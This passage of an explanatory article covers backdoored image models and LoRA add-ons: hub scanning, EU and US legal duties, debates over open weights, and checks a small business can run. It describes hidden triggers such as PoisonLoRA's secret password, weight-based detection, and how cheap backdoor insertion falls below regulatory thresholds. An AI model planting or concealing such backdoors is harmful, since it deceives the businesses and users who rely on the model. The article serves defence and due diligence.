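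Few developers seem to do the checking that hubs leave to them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a text classifier that scanners had flagged for unsafe pickle instructions. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 public code repositories. People had also fine-tuned 24 models from it and used it in 82 apps on Hugging Face. A warning on the model's page may never reach someone who gets the model through one of those apps.

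### What the law requires of each party

Separate EU acts with staggered dates now cover several parts of this chain. The most recent change is the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, but an unofficial guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it didn't roll back anything already in force.

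| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | AI Act duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for breaking those duties; transparency rules for AI-generated content |
| September 11, 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
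| December 9, 2026 | Deadline for countries to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after that date |
| August 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 |
| December 11, 2027 | Remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |

The AI Act's main rules for developers concern "general-purpose" models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a text-to-image model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ calculations, which is typical of a model with a billion weights trained on a large dataset. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has slightly fewer than a billion weights, so the model is near the threshold. The Commission treats the threshold as a guide, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

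These developers must write technical documentation for regulators, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for following copyright law. They must also tell companies that build on the model the type and source of the training data and how the data was selected. A buyer would want this kind of information when checking a model's origins.

Developers of open-source models may be exempt from providing the documentation, but they must still provide the public summary and the copyright policy. The exemption applies only if they publish the weights, the architecture and information about use, under a licence that allows free use, modification and sharing without monetisation. Krea 2 has open weights but probably wouldn't qualify, because its licence limits free commercial use to small companies.

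The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must run adversarial tests and protect the model from tampering and theft. The law presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models. Below that level, developers mostly have to produce documents, and they could meet all their duties without looking for a backdoor.

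Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a base model at the 10²³-calculation line, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² calculations. Training a LoRA like PoisonLoRA's for 25 minutes on a graphics card that does 100 trillion calculations a second would use 1.5 × 10¹⁷, so reaching the threshold would take more than 200,000 such LoRAs.

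The Commission chose a high computation threshold to spare small developers paperwork, which is reasonable because most fine-tuning is harmless. But computation is a poor measure of backdoor risk, since adding a backdoor can take so little that these rules don't cover the people who do it. Laws on fraud or computer misuse could still apply to someone who added one deliberately.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data, whether the product is free or paid. The law also covers anyone who substantially changes a system, which can include fine-tuning that materially alters what the system does. A company that released a fine-tuned image generator to Californians could therefore have to post a summary that the EU's rules wouldn't require. It's less clear whether a LoRA file on its own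 would count as a "system or service".

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under its recitals, which explain how to read the law, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself make a model hub a seller, so a hub that only stores other people's models would avoid most of the act. The act also generally excludes pure online services, unless a product depends on them to work.

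The new ban on sexual images could affect a host more directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans supplying systems that are intended to make such images, or that lack adequate safeguards and could foreseeably and repeatedly make them. A host that unknowingly ran an add-on with a secret password like PoisonLoRA's might argue that it couldn't foresee the result. That argument would be much weaker after a complaint, because under the recitals, suppliers should correct reported misuse. This expectation depends partly on how the supplier released the system, including whether it was open source, presumably because a developer can't fix copies on other people's computers. The ban doesn't cover images that a company makes accidentally while using the system for something lawful.

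**Companies that build or sell a product.** From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require app makers that sell software with an image generator in the EU to check third-party components and keep a software bill of materials. They must already report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. These duties fit flaws like those in Diffusers well. It is less clear whether they cover a backdoor that makes a model draw a logo, because the act defines software as computer code and a model's weights are numbers.

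The revised Product Liability Directive sets out when a manufacturer must compensate someone for harm from a defective product, and it now explicitly includes software. Free, open-source software that its maker supplies outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If malware in an image app destroyed a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim. The café owner couldn't claim under the directive for her reprinted posters, because they're a business loss. She would have to rely on her contract with the supplier or on other national laws.

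US federal guidance is more demanding, but it is voluntary. In July 2024, the standards agency NIST published SP 800-218A, on secure development of generative AI. It recommends that organisations verify the integrity, provenance and security of models they acquire before using them, and it specifically includes adaptation layers, a category that covers LoRAs.

### Does open release make checking easier?

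Supporters of open weights argue that they let more people examine a model and make users less dependent on its developer. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, adds that governments can run them on their own hardware, under their own laws, and that openness about training and evaluation helps regulators. Critics point out that nobody can supervise or recall downloaded copies. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user can cheaply remove a downloaded model's safety training, and that the original provider's rules, usage logs and audit trail don't come with the file.

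The argument about many inspectors is weaker for weights than for ordinary code, because a programmer can often see what suspicious code does by reading it. TokenScanner caught most backdoored LoRAs from their weights alone, though it also flagged many harmless ones. Maruseac's claim that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious is therefore slightly too pessimistic. Maruseac also says that people will find out only by running the model, but running it reveals a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger.

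Many models have few inspectors. Hugging Face's spring review found that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. An obscure LoRA could easily go unexamined by anyone with the skill to test it.

Independence and research are stronger arguments for open weights. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using the version it tested and show that version to an investigator later. Researchers also needed open weights for almost all the attacks and defences described above. They couldn't have run TokenScanner on DALL-E, for example. But open weights do little to help anyone confirm what a model was made from, because the training data may still be private.

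Critics are largely right that a model is hard to recall once it has been distributed. A hash can identify exact copies of a bad file, but merging the file with another or saving it at lower precision gives it a new hash. Nguyen and colleagues found five code repositories that had packed the flagged text classifier into ready-to-run software bundles. Deleting the original page on the hub wouldn't remove those copies.

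Hubs could do more to warn people. Civitai already lets anyone submit the hashes of up to 100 local files at once and see which of its models they match, and its records can show when moderators have taken a model down. A program that checked a user's folder every week could use this information to provide basic recall notices. However, the lookup currently omits unmatched files without explanation, so a missing result could mean that a model was withdrawn or that it was never on Civitai.

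The best protection against backdoors would probably be open weights from a publisher that signs its files, run by a host willing to use that exact version, because a host can withdraw a bad model for all its customers at once.

### What a small company can do before deployment

The café owner can do several useful checks in an afternoon, though she can't audit a training set. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* suggests first checking where the base model came from and whether its developer has disclosed the training data. It also recommends using safetensors files, keeping a written record of the exact version, and never letting a live product fetch whatever version is "latest".

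Anyone who downloads a model should save the original file with its full SHA-256 hash, the publisher's name, the date and any signature, in case they ever have to show which file they used. Saving these takes a few minutes, but it is almost impossible to do properly after the publisher has deleted the page.

Next, she can test the prompts she expects to use. Suppose her menu has 60 drinks and she makes five pictures of each. At five seconds per picture, all 300 take 25 minutes. If a backdoor puts a logo in half the pictures of one drink, the chance that all five miss it is:

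0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Making the same pictures from the same starting noise without the add-on takes another 25 minutes and shows whether the base model draws the logo by itself. She should use the add-on's normal strength and activation word when testing it, because some backdoors disappear without them. She should also repeat the test after any change to the base model, the add-on or its strength.

This works because she knows roughly what she'll type. It won't find a secret password, and it's much less useful for a company whose customers can type anything. That company needs an easy way for customers to report strange pictures and a way to switch off one add-on without shutting down the whole product. A person should also check every picture before it goes on a poster or a box.

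If she pays a supplier, she can ask which base model and add-ons it uses, whether it will warn her before changing them, and who pays for reprinting if a hidden logo gets printed. A small customer may not get every promise in writing, but it's a bad sign if a supplier can't name its base model.

She could also avoid the stranger's add-on by training her own LoRA on watercolours she owns or has permission to use. She'd still depend on the base model's developer and the training software, but she would know every picture her add-on was trained on.
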